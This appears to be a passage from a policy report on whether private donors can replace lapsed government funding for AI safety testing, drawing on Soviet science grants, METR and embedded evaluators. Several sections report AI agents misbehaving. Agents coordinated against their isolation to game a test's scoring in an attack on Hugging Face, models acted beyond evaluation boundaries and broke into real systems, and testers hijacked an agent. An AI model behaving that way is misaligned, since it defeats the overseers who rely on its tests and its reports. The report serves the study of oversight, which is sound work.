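"Still in science" means a scientist published at least one article in the period, so the measure misses people who did research without publishing. The estimates also describe scientists near the cutoff, who were established but not very productive, with about four articles each between 1978 and 1986. They are less informative about the leading researchers whom a donor might most want to keep.

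Ganguli tested the design by applying the same rule to 1978–1983, when there was no grant, and found no later jump in publications. A second method, which compared everyone just above the cutoff with everyone just below it, gave a rise of only 20% a year. That is consistent with the table. The grant increased articles by about 137% among people who received it because of the cutoff, and 15% of 137% is about 20%. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017), the published version of the study, covers a programme of more than 28,000 scientists. It also found that grants more than doubled publications for scientists near the cutoff and had long-lasting effects.

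The grants cost little. Ganguli calculated that $70,500 in grants to 141 recipients near the cutoff produced 683 extra articles, or about $103 per article, excluding the foundation's administrative costs. The 26,000 individual grants of $500 each came to about $13 million, roughly 5% of the $250 million that Soros reportedly spent through the foundation by 1997.

Grants usually have much smaller effects than this. Ganguli attributes the difference to scarcity, since American scientists who miss one grant can often find another, while Soviet scientists had almost nowhere else to apply. Her regional results support that explanation. Outside Moscow, the grant kept many people in science. In Moscow, where living costs were higher and other jobs and funders were easier to find, it had no detectable effect on whether scientists stayed in research. It did reduce emigration by 32 percentage points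 among Moscow scientists who remained in research.

The foundation also gave $1,000 to each of about 2,000 leading scientists to share among their research teams. These grants raised the leaders' output but also seem to have made it easier for them to emigrate, perhaps because being more productive helped them get posts abroad. In a larger round that followed, more than 200 American and European scientists helped choose about 900 projects to receive a total of $45 million to $50 million, according to Webb. Soros had always intended the foundation as a stopgap until more permanent donors arrived. He cut back its work about three years after founding it, and Gwynne reported in *George Soros Reduces Scope Of His International Science Foundation* that other donors had not followed with lasting support.

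### How much of this applies to AI safety

What follows is inference from other fields. AI safety researchers have better job options than almost anyone in these studies, which makes them more like Ganguli's scientists in Moscow than those elsewhere. The most senior new post in the US institute's budget request would pay a yearly salary more than 300 times the size of Soros's grant, and even that might not keep someone with an offer from an AI company. Soros could also wait until 1993 because most of the Academy's scientists were still working there, whereas an AI testing team might break up within weeks of losing its funding.

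The field is small, so averages could mislead. Losing three people in a hundred stops a line of testing if one of them is the only tester on a team who understands both biological weapons and language models. Replacing that person might take longer than the lapse.

A researcher who leaves a public institute may keep doing safety work. An evaluator who joins Anthropic or Google can go on looking for dangerous capabilities in new models, whereas a biologist who moves to an unrelated job takes most of her specialised knowledge out of the field. When evaluators make such moves, the number of departures overstates how much research is lost. But the research becomes less independent, because the evaluator now works for the company whose product she tests, and that company decides what to publish. Babina and colleagues found a shift towards patents and established companies at universities, which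 makes this a reasonable worry, though nobody has shown that it happens in AI safety.

Rapid progress also makes stored knowledge less valuable. Hacking tests from 2024 may be of little use for evaluating a model released in late 2026, so losing old results might not set a team back much. But the same pace makes the lapse itself more harmful. Tarassenko estimates that a team that stops for a year would miss three generations of advanced models, and it cannot go back and test them before their release. Slower research, such as mathematical work on how training shapes a model's behaviour, probably keeps its value longer and would suffer more from losing people who know why earlier attempts failed.

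How a team is funded probably matters as much as what it studies. A university group with several grants resembles the labs in which Tham and colleagues found no effect, and it could probably survive losing a single British alignment grant. The US institute depends mainly on one appropriation, so it looks more like a lab with a single R01. Yet its most damaging lapse so far, the halt in publishing assessments, did not require anyone to lose a salary, and researchers who care about publishing could leave even if they are still being paid.

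Access to unreleased models may be the hardest thing to rebuild after an interruption. AI companies share these models with the US institute voluntarily, and during a long lapse they could decide that outside testing is not worth the trouble. Their agreements with the institute survived the change of president in January 2025, but testing continued then, so this is weak evidence of what companies would do if it stopped. By the time government testing resumed, the companies might have hired their own auditors and seen no reason to let the government back in.

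## Which functions private money can replace

A donor could easily replace the US institute's $10 million but could not buy the security clearances or legal powers that only a government can grant. The third premise of the case for a backstop, that private money can replace what a lapse takes away, therefore holds for only some functions. The table lists six functions, including legal compulsion, which the US institute has never had but some legislators want to give to government testers.

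| Function | What it needs besides money | Whether a private body has done it |
|---|---|---|
| Research and published methods | Skilled staff, computing power and sometimes a company's cooperation | Yes, routinely |
| Testing models before release | Access to unreleased models, and secure facilities | Yes, when companies allow it |
| Use of classified threat information | Clearances, and agencies willing to share | Only on the government's behalf |
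| Voluntary standards | Agreement among companies, and trust from everyone else | Yes, often with AI companies taking part |
| Advice inside government | Officials who ask for it and share their plans | In part, through testimony and briefings |
| Legal compulsion | A statute or a court order | No |

### Money is the smaller obstacle

Private donors could not have matched the $2.45 billion in grants that the NIH withdrew in 2025. Coefficient Giving expects to commit roughly $1 billion to AI safety this year, and putting all of that towards the NIH grants would have covered about 41% of the loss. Donors facing a loss of that size also have to choose which scientists to fund. George Soros's publication rule let him choose quickly, but without considering what each scientist planned to do next.

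A $10 million institute is a different proposition, because a large donor could cover its whole budget without having to choose among its projects.

One private tester already has more money than the institute. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, announced in its list of updates in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Even spread over four years, that is nearly $18 million a year. METR would still have to compete with AI companies for staff, as the institute does.

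### Research and standards

Private laboratories already do much of the research that a government institute does, and a donor can support work on openly available models without anyone's permission. Some projects also need a company's help. In October 2026 METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked the system that OpenAI uses to detect misbehaviour by its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses that they could hardly have found from outside the company.

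Private money can also replace voluntary standards fairly easily, at least in form. NIST cannot force a company to follow its AI guidelines, so a private standard has the same legal force. OpenAI has promised to work with other leading developers on industry standards "with or without government support". Staff at the evaluator METR helped write AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' independence, access and transparency, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

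A private standard may be harder to trust than one from NIST, which has no AI product to sell, because companies that help write a private standard have an interest in making it easy to meet. Donors could pay independent scientists and consumer groups to help draft it, but they cannot make companies adopt a strict standard when a lenient one is available.

Government and private bodies can also divide the work. In February 2025 the US institute agreed to develop tests with Scale AI, a private company. Scale would run the tests, and developers could decide whether to share the results with the government, according to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. Under such an arrangement, the private partner could keep running existing tests if government funding lapsed, but the government would no longer improve them or act on the results.

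### Testing models before release

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, both before release. OpenAI gave METR two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and access to the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a task before answering. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and METR (2026) states that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its public summary. Readers therefore have to trust both that METR tested the model well and that OpenAI's review did not distort the summary.

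Access has nevertheless improved a good deal. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR's predecessor said when it tested GPT-4 that a reliable judgement would require the final version of the model and a chance to train it further. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside their companies. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanks them for more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations.

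Government testers have done similar work. In 2025, a team at the US institute found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's protections at first seemed to make the flaws harmless, but the team bypassed them by combining conventional hacking with agent hijacking, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). A private team with the same mix of skills and early access could presumably have found the flaws too.

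Secure facilities are a harder requirement, because a model that can break into computers may do so during a test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models acted beyond the intended boundaries of an evaluation. METR also reported two security incidents of its own, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A company could reasonably cite such incidents as a reason to share less, so a donor who wants a credible testing team has to pay for security as well as researchers.

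The science of evaluation is weak whoever does the testing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative about untested settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said that they become less accurate as testers move from single models to groups of interacting agents. A donor who replaced all of a government's tests would have the same problem.

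### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The fullest example of a private body doing the work of a public investigator followed the attack on Hugging Face. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July 2026 that its own agents were responsible, about a week after the attack peaked. On 28 July METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents. The main questions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, were what "motives" led to the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them.

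The next day OpenAI agreed to an investigation by two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist. It covered seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists what the agreement left out: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and OpenAI's safeguards and response to the attack.

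OpenAI first gave the team two days on its premises, then invited it back twice, for six days in total. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They received about 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had improvised and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their raw chains of thought. They could ask for more data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not query the unreleased model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not access either.

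An investigator who depends on the company for evidence has to worry about what is missing. OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so transcripts by looking for signs of intrusion, which could have given a skewed picture. On the third visit it supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The team then took a random sample of 100 messages, tried to find the action that had produced each one, and estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This is good evidence that OpenAI had not withheld most of the evidence about the board, but it is much weaker evidence about activity elsewhere.

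The team published a 91-page report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account. The team found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to work in isolation had communicated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it, whereas news reports had often described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers. The report gave the public a better understanding of the agents' reasoning than the earlier press accounts had.

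The investigators acknowledged that they could not check much of their own analysis. They had too much material to read, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. They found errors in its work and expected that they had missed others. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. With outside funding, they could have paid for another company's model to repeat the analysis, but only if OpenAI had let it read the transcripts.

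OpenAI also had considerable power over the text. It had agreed to let the team describe the investigation's scope and terms, but it could remove any other non-public information. It removed some details of how it had trained and used the unreleased model. Wijk and colleagues also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had made no other redactions important to their conclusions.

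METR took no payment from OpenAI, but in six working days the team used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, equal to 4% of the US institute's annual budget. A donor could pay for such credits and remove one source of dependence. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company hired CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm, to check its key findings, but METR and Redwood neither saw that report in advance nor verified its claims.

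Despite these limits, the investigation is strong evidence that private researchers can do useful public work during a lapse. The team published four weeks after agreeing terms, at a time when the US institute had been told not to publish its model assessments. The investigation is weaker evidence that private researchers could do such work against a company's wishes, because OpenAI had invited the team in.

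### The pledges to embed evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. With that access, evaluators could follow a model's development and question the staff responsible, instead of testing the model for a few days before release.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given this access to six METR employees. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic says it cannot veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing what was redacted. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant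 control over what evaluators could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The table shows how much the arrangements at the two companies differ.

| Company and evaluator | Work | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
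| Anthropic, SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Whether models could work covertly against their developers | OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may interview |
| OpenAI, METR | Misbehaviour in one very large training run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| OpenAI, Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | No public results on internal-only models |
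| OpenAI, Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that the projects are short, that the evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that none of the evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an evaluator's team. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article's account of the limits matches what the evaluators have announced.

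Some of OpenAI's terms protect independence. Apollo has a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and promises further embedded work. By early December, then, Anthropic had largely kept its pledge with one evaluator, while OpenAI had begun a more limited programme.

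Evaluators also rely on employees who feel free to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three staff members for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, evaluators may learn little from frightened staff, even with a good contract.

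### Access that a company can withdraw

An evaluator that no longer depends on government may come to depend on the companies it evaluates. Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests of its Claude models after some of them broke into real organisations' systems, and had resumed the tests by the end of August, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026). The pause was probably sensible, but Anthropic alone decided when the testing would stop and start, and a company could use the same power to avoid an embarrassing result.

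Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison fits METR's daily work better than its authority. Bank inspectors have a legal right to access that the bank cannot revoke, whereas Anthropic grants METR's access and could decline to renew the arrangement if relations soured.

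Payment creates a second form of dependence, which philanthropy can do more to reduce. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm that it will pay directly and already runs a joint business group with. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter opposing other significant commercial ties of this kind. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding. A foundation could fund those non-profits, though some conflict of interest would remain if the foundation's own wealth is in AI shares.

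The US institute has no legal right to see models and depends on voluntary access too, but it has more leverage than a donor-funded replacement would. A company that shuts out the Commerce Department has to consider that the department can restrict its exports, as it did with Mythos and Fable. Shutting out a non-profit risks bad publicity, which matters less to a company that can choose a more accommodating evaluator. Donors could make such an evaluator harder to find by supporting several that insist on the same minimum terms, but this would not help if a company refused them all.

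### What still requires a government

Representative Josh Gottheimer, whose bill would require government reviews of powerful models, said on 17 November that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace those reviews, according to MeriTalk. He is right about clearances, because only the government can grant them, and an administration that has lost interest in testing has little reason to clear outside testers. Some private organisations handle secrets for the government, but they could also lose access if political support lapsed.

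Security clearances matter most for the risks that Gottheimer's bill covers, such as serious cyber attacks and help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Private specialists can test whether a model gives dangerous help in those fields, but without clearances they may not know which methods a hostile state is already trying, so they could miss the help that matters most. Much research on misaligned AI does not have this problem. For example, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack needed OpenAI's records but mention no need for classified intelligence in their account.

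Gottheimer's point about capacity is less convincing. METR's recent commitments are about seven times the US institute's annual budget. Government reviewers can also run short of time, and his own bill would let a developer release its model if the government missed its review deadline. A defender of private testing could add that a backstop does not have to be as good as a full government review. During a lapse, the alternative may be no public review at all, and a private team that keeps its skills and methods current could help the government start again. This argument holds for testing that companies already permit, but it does not answer his objection about classified threats.

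Private experts can give advice, but officials decide whether to ask for it and how much to tell them. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony about incidents involving AI agents, from which legislators could learn what had gone wrong at OpenAI. Such testimony is no substitute for an official who sees a draft export order and warns colleagues that it is based on a misunderstanding of the test results. However, the US institute seems to have had little influence over the Mythos decision even with its position in government, so private advisers would have less to replace than its formal role suggests.

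No donor can compel a company to hand over a model or explain an incident, but California can at least try through the courts. Its attorney general sued OpenAI in November, describing the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. A lawsuit can force a company to produce documents, but usually long after the event, and testers need access before a model is released.

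A law could instead give private evaluators some public authority. OpenAI supports two California bills on the subject, one on infrastructure for independent safety assessments and another on standards for AI auditors. The draft Great American AI Act would go further by having the Commerce Department license private organisations to audit models and requiring leading developers to engage one. Donors could then fund auditors who had a legal way to gain access to the companies. However, Transformer points out that the draft would not require developers to follow the auditors' recommendations.

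## How steady philanthropy is

Philanthropic support for AI safety has been no steadier than government support. Since 2022, one large donor has lost his fortune, the largest donors have dropped some of their causes, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported individual researchers since 2017, has closed. But these losses had little to do with government policy, which supports the weaker form of the fourth premise, that private money at least fails at different times from public money. This may become less true, because much of the new money is in AI shares and US officials have pressured foundations since 2025.

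### One donor's share

Manifund, a platform for small grants, estimates in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) that it and 12 other AI safety funders gave $566 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving supplied an estimated $409 million of that, or about 72%, including some grants on risks other than AI. The share would be 69% using the $351 million that Coefficient Giving itself reports.

The 13 funders together expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, and Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is 54% of that. The fall in its share is uncertain. Manifund describes the $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks in general, so Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding alone may be lower. But the total includes an estimated $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November. Without that money, Coefficient Giving's share would be 62%.

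Some of the other funders also draw on Dustin Moskovitz's fortune. Jaan Tallinn was the only donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round until 2026, when Moskovitz joined him. Moskovitz is paying for $29 million of the $63 million that the round recommended. He also gives to Lightcone Commons, a new fund that expects to grant about $45 million in its first round. A laboratory with grants from Coefficient Giving and both of these funds could lose money from all three if Moskovitz stopped giving, even though they appear to be independent.

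Lewars (2026) says in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* that a good test of concentration is whether another funder could become a grantee's main supporter if the current one left. He thinks that often none could. Lewars advises wealthy donors and acknowledges that this gives him an interest in the question, but the figures support his view. If Coefficient Giving halved its expected giving for 2026, the other 12 funders would have to give 59% more to make up for it. The same cut in 2025 would have required them to more than double their giving.

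Donor concentration matters less for the US institute's budget than for standing capacity. Eight of the 13 funders expect to give at least $40 million in 2026, so several could provide $10 million. But the private teams that would carry on during a lapse in government funding may themselves depend on a single donor. Redwood Research and Epoch AI both have large grants from Coefficient Giving.

Lewars also considers the main argument against having more large donors, which is that if each can act alone, a harmful project can get funded when only the most enthusiastic of them supports it. He replies that a handful of professional funders who share information would face little of this risk, and that a single dominant funder can also make harmful grants, with no peer to dissuade it.

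### When a donor's fortune disappears

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was briefly one of the field's largest donors. His FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and planned to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By 1 September it had awarded $160 million, according to Fortune (2022). FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and the fund's staff resigned that week because they could no longer process grants.

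The $160 million covered several causes, including a $10 million award to a vaccine company, and some of it had not reached the recipients. Bankman-Fried's family foundation also put on hold the April 2023 and April 2024 payments of its multi-year grant to ProPublica, an investigative news organisation. Even grantees who had received their money could lose it, because FTX's creditors might demand it back. By contrast, a government that terminates a grant usually stops only future payments.

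After FTX collapsed, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, invited affected grantees working on AI risk, biosecurity and related causes to apply for replacement funding. It did not promise to honour FTX's commitments. It judged applications by its usual standard, which it expected to raise, and warned that it might reject many. It recorded $753,162 for individuals who needed help with career changes after the collapse. That sum understates the rescue because grants to organisations are recorded separately. The rescue left the field more dependent on its largest remaining donor.

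The collapse came a year before the first government AI safety institutes opened, so it is little evidence of whether public and private support would fail together. Fraud at a cryptocurrency company caused it, and that fraud had no connection with public science budgets. If a government programme had existed at the time, it could have carried on.

### When a donor loses interest

The MacArthur Foundation decided to stop funding work on nuclear weapons while it could still afford to continue. It had supported the field since the 1980s and gave $130.2 million to 94 organisations under its final programme, according to Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding*. In February 2021 it published an assessment that found no clear path from its grants to the programme's goals within the planned period. It emailed grantees that month to say it would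 leave the field. John Tierney, who runs an arms control centre, said he didn't think anyone he knew in the field had expected it.

MacArthur gave its grantees much more warning than FTX did. It spent roughly $30 million over three years on an orderly exit, including $12.8 million for ten organisations it considered central to the field. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), all ten tried to raise other money and nearly half found some. A few grantees told the evaluators that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, partly for lack of funding. These findings come from interviews, many of them with people who wanted MacArthur to stay.

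The effect on total funding is harder to establish. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022), Toma estimated that MacArthur supplied about $15 million of the $47 million that private donors gave each year. Longview Philanthropy, a new donor, planned to give around $10 million a year, so she forecast a gap of only $5 million. She still expected a massive and perhaps irreversible loss of expertise. Founders Pledge, which runs a fund that saves money for future needs, had earlier put the gap at over $7 million. It supported her analysis so that donors could judge whether the gap was worth filling.

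Nuclear philanthropy was already shrinking before MacArthur's funding ended. The forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* gives annual totals falling from $83.7 million in 2018 to $27.2 million in 2021. A low total after 2023 would therefore not show how much of the decline was due to the loss of MacArthur's funding.

Later evidence suggests new donors did not restore the field. In April 2025, Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* said support for policy research and new experts had dwindled. Carnegie and its partners offered up to $10.2 million, less than MacArthur used to give in a year. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* reports that the consortium's first round awarded $5.4 million from more than $68 million in promising proposals. Good proposals probably outnumbered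 grants before MacArthur left too, but the consortium could fund only about 8% of the amount requested.

The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation also left the nuclear field. It began a temporary programme in 2008 without setting an end date and made its last grants in 2014, according to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015). MacArthur's exit showed that a foundation can leave at a bad time. Russia invaded Ukraine a year after MacArthur announced its exit, and the foundation did not reverse its decision.

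AI safety grantees saw a milder change of priorities in 2024, when Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Moskovitz, stopped funding some smaller causes. These made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one area. Good Ventures said its leaders had taken on more subjects than they had the time and energy to oversee, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the work.

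The percentages are small because they are shares of the donor's whole budget. A specialist group that received most of its money from Good Ventures could lose nearly all of that money in a cut that barely changed the foundation's total spending. Good Ventures also declined to fund research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, then became willing to consider funding it again in October 2025. A backstop is limited as much by its leaders' attention as by its money. A donor with $1 billion could refuse to rescue a $10 million programme because it would take too much time or attract too much controversy.

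Smaller funders have also been unsteady. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and closed in August 2026. The Navigation Fund announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found no sign that the programme had gone ahead.

### New money in AI shares

The newest donors could reduce the field's dependence on Tuna and Moskovitz, but so far they have pledged much more than they have paid. The OpenAI Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants under its AI resilience programme, which includes AI model safety. By late September it had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programmes, about a quarter of the $815 million it had announced. Manifund counted only three publicly named staff on the AI resilience team, and researchers could not apply to the foundation for AI safety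 funding.

Anthropic's founders and employees could eventually give far more. Lewars expects a windfall of more than $37 billion from AI wealth, and the company's stock market listing in November made it easier for shareholders to turn their pledges into cash. But large donors may struggle to give away that much. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell, a funder of global health charities, together gave about $1.4 billion last year. Lewars doubts that either can more than double its giving in a year, which means much of the new wealth could sit unspent for some time.

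Unspent wealth could serve as an unplanned reserve, but its size would depend on the AI market. Suppose a founder has $10 billion in AI shares and gives away 5% of their value each year, or $500 million. If the shares fall by 60%, 5% comes to $200 million. The founder could keep giving $500 million, but that would use up 12.5% of the remaining $4 billion every year, and few donors would promise that in advance.

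Whether this makes a backstop unreliable depends on what causes the fall. The table lists some possibilities, which are inferences rather than measured effects.

| Event | Government support for safety work | Value of AI shares |
|---|---|---|
| Investors lose confidence in AI | May fall, if politicians lose interest too | Falls |
| A government drops safety work to help the industry grow | Falls | Probably rises |
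| An AI system causes a serious accident | Probably rises | Probably falls |
| A government ends testing and restricts a company it distrusts | Falls | That company's shares fall |

Donors whose wealth comes from AI would be a good backstop if a government abandoned safety testing to please the industry, because they would probably be richer when researchers needed their money. They would be a poor one if confidence in AI collapsed generally, because companies would still be running powerful models while governments and donors might both have less money to study them, or less interest in doing so.

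A government can also damage a donor's wealth by acting against a single company. If export controls like those on Mythos and Fable seriously reduced Anthropic's sales, its founders would have less to give, even if officials weren't targeting their philanthropy. Donors could avoid much of this risk by selling AI shares early and diversifying, though they would give up any later gains on those shares.

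Donors whose wealth comes from AI companies also have a financial interest in the results of the research they fund. A donor whose fortune is in Anthropic shares could lose money if a test they funded led regulators to delay an Anthropic model. Even an honest donor may find it easier to fund research that companies can use than research that argues for restricting them. The problem is especially acute for the OpenAI Foundation because it controls the company whose models independent researchers most need to test.

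Coefficient Giving has tried to limit the conflict in its own investments. In October 2026 it said that when it and Good Ventures invest in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, they will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. That removes a financial reason to favour those companies in its policy grants. The Astralis Foundation, based in Britain and Sweden, goes further and refuses donations from major AI companies and their employees. It planned to direct about $100 million in 2026, so large funders can exist without AI company money. Coefficient Giving expects to give ten times as much.

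### Political pressure on donors

Congress can reduce the money a foundation has to give by changing tax law, even though foundations don't depend on annual appropriations. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax bill that would have raised the yearly tax on private foundations' investment income from 1.39% to as much as 10%. The top rate would have applied to foundations with at least $5 billion in assets, so a $6 billion foundation that earned 7% would have paid $42 million a year instead of just under $6 million. The extra $36 million would have been more than three times the US institute's budget, but the foundation would still have kept 90% of its investment income. The Senate removed the increase before the bill became law in July.

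Investigations could do more harm because they create uncertainty even when they find nothing. In September 2025 Trump signed a memorandum ordering federal agencies to investigate the funders of political violence. The same month, a senior Justice Department official reportedly asked federal prosecutors to plan investigations of the Open Society Foundations, George Soros's philanthropy. The foundations denied supporting violence. The memorandum did not mention AI, so it is evidence of what an administration is willing to do to foundations it opposes, but not of a particular threat to AI safety donors.

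Officials have also attacked people and companies close to AI safety. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain regulation that would suit it, which the company denied. Although he was criticizing the company's lobbying rather than research grants, this matters to the reliability of private funding because Anthropic's founders and employees may become some of the field's largest donors.

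How likely donors are to face political pressure when public funding lapses depends on why the government withdrew. If Congress fails to agree on a budget, the US institute could lose money without anyone in government objecting to its work. Officials would have no reason to obstruct a donor who helped, and some might welcome the help. If an administration ended testing because it thought safety research was a cover for censorship or regulation, it would probably see a donor's replacement programme as opposition to its policy. It could then threaten the donor's tax status, open an investigation or exclude the donor's grantees from federal contracts. Many donors would become hesitant well before a court ruled on any of these actions.

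The administration's record fits neither case neatly, because it has asked Congress for more money for the institute but stopped the institute from publishing assessments. A donor might meet little resistance when paying for more testing, but could face a serious legal dispute for paying former officials to publish what the institute had withheld.

Donors outside the United States would be harder for the US government to pressure. The Swiss non-profit Macroscopic, the Berlin foundation Global Technology Risk and Astralis expect to donate up to about $210 million combined in 2026, or 11% of Manifund's total. Their American grantees would still be subject to US law, so foreign money reduces the pressure on funders more than on researchers.

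### What foundations can do that governments cannot

Private funders can act much faster than Congress. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants, takes five days on average to decide on awards of up to $20,000, and about 12 days for grants of up to $200,000 to people moving into the field. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets around 40 people recommend quick grants from budgets that total about $20 million. Such speed could help an evaluator who has just lost a government salary and has an offer from an AI company.

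Larger programmes are often slower. Schmidt Sciences, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt fund, closed two calls for AI safety proposals in May 2026 and promised decisions that summer, but it had announced no awards by 1 November. Donors can also withdraw support quickly. In October the Survival and Flourishing Fund cancelled the rest of a recommended grant three days after announcing it, because it objected to the recipient's public statements. Researchers who rely on private money may therefore need to worry about their donors' opinions.

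Foundations can also increase their spending when governments cut theirs. MacArthur, which had left the nuclear field, raised its payout from 5.25% of its assets to at least 6% for 2025 and 2026 in response to federal cuts (Cummings, 2026, *Major Foundations Pledge Hundreds of Millions More to Counter Federal Cuts*). Physics Today reports that some philanthropies extended their support for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Foundations and non-profits directly funded only about 15% of the nearly $115 billion spent on research at American universities and non-profit institutes in 2023, so they could not have replaced the federal government. In AI safety, by contrast, private donors already provide most of the funding.

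Donors can also commit money for several years at a time. In September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers promised €50 million for AI safety over three to seven years, while the US institute needs a new appropriation every year. But ProPublica's experience shows that a grantee should not treat promised payments as cash. A donor protects a grantee much better by paying several years of a grant upfront, because the grantee can then keep working if the donor loses interest.

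An endowment protects a programme for longer still. If a research organisation spent 4% of its endowment each year, it would need $250 million to replace the US institute's $10 million budget permanently. That is about a quarter of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. The research organisation, not the foundation, would have to own the money. MacArthur left nuclear security even though it had its own endowment. Carnegie, also endowed, has funded that field since 1983, making more than 600 grants, because its leaders have kept choosing to.

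## When a reserve is worth its cost, and what form it should take

A backstop is a form of insurance. The donor bears its cost every year but benefits mainly when government support lapses. The fifth premise of the case for a backstop is that a reserve does more good than other uses of the same money. Whether this is true depends on how often lapses happen, how much damage each one does, how much of that damage the reserve prevents and what else the money could achieve.

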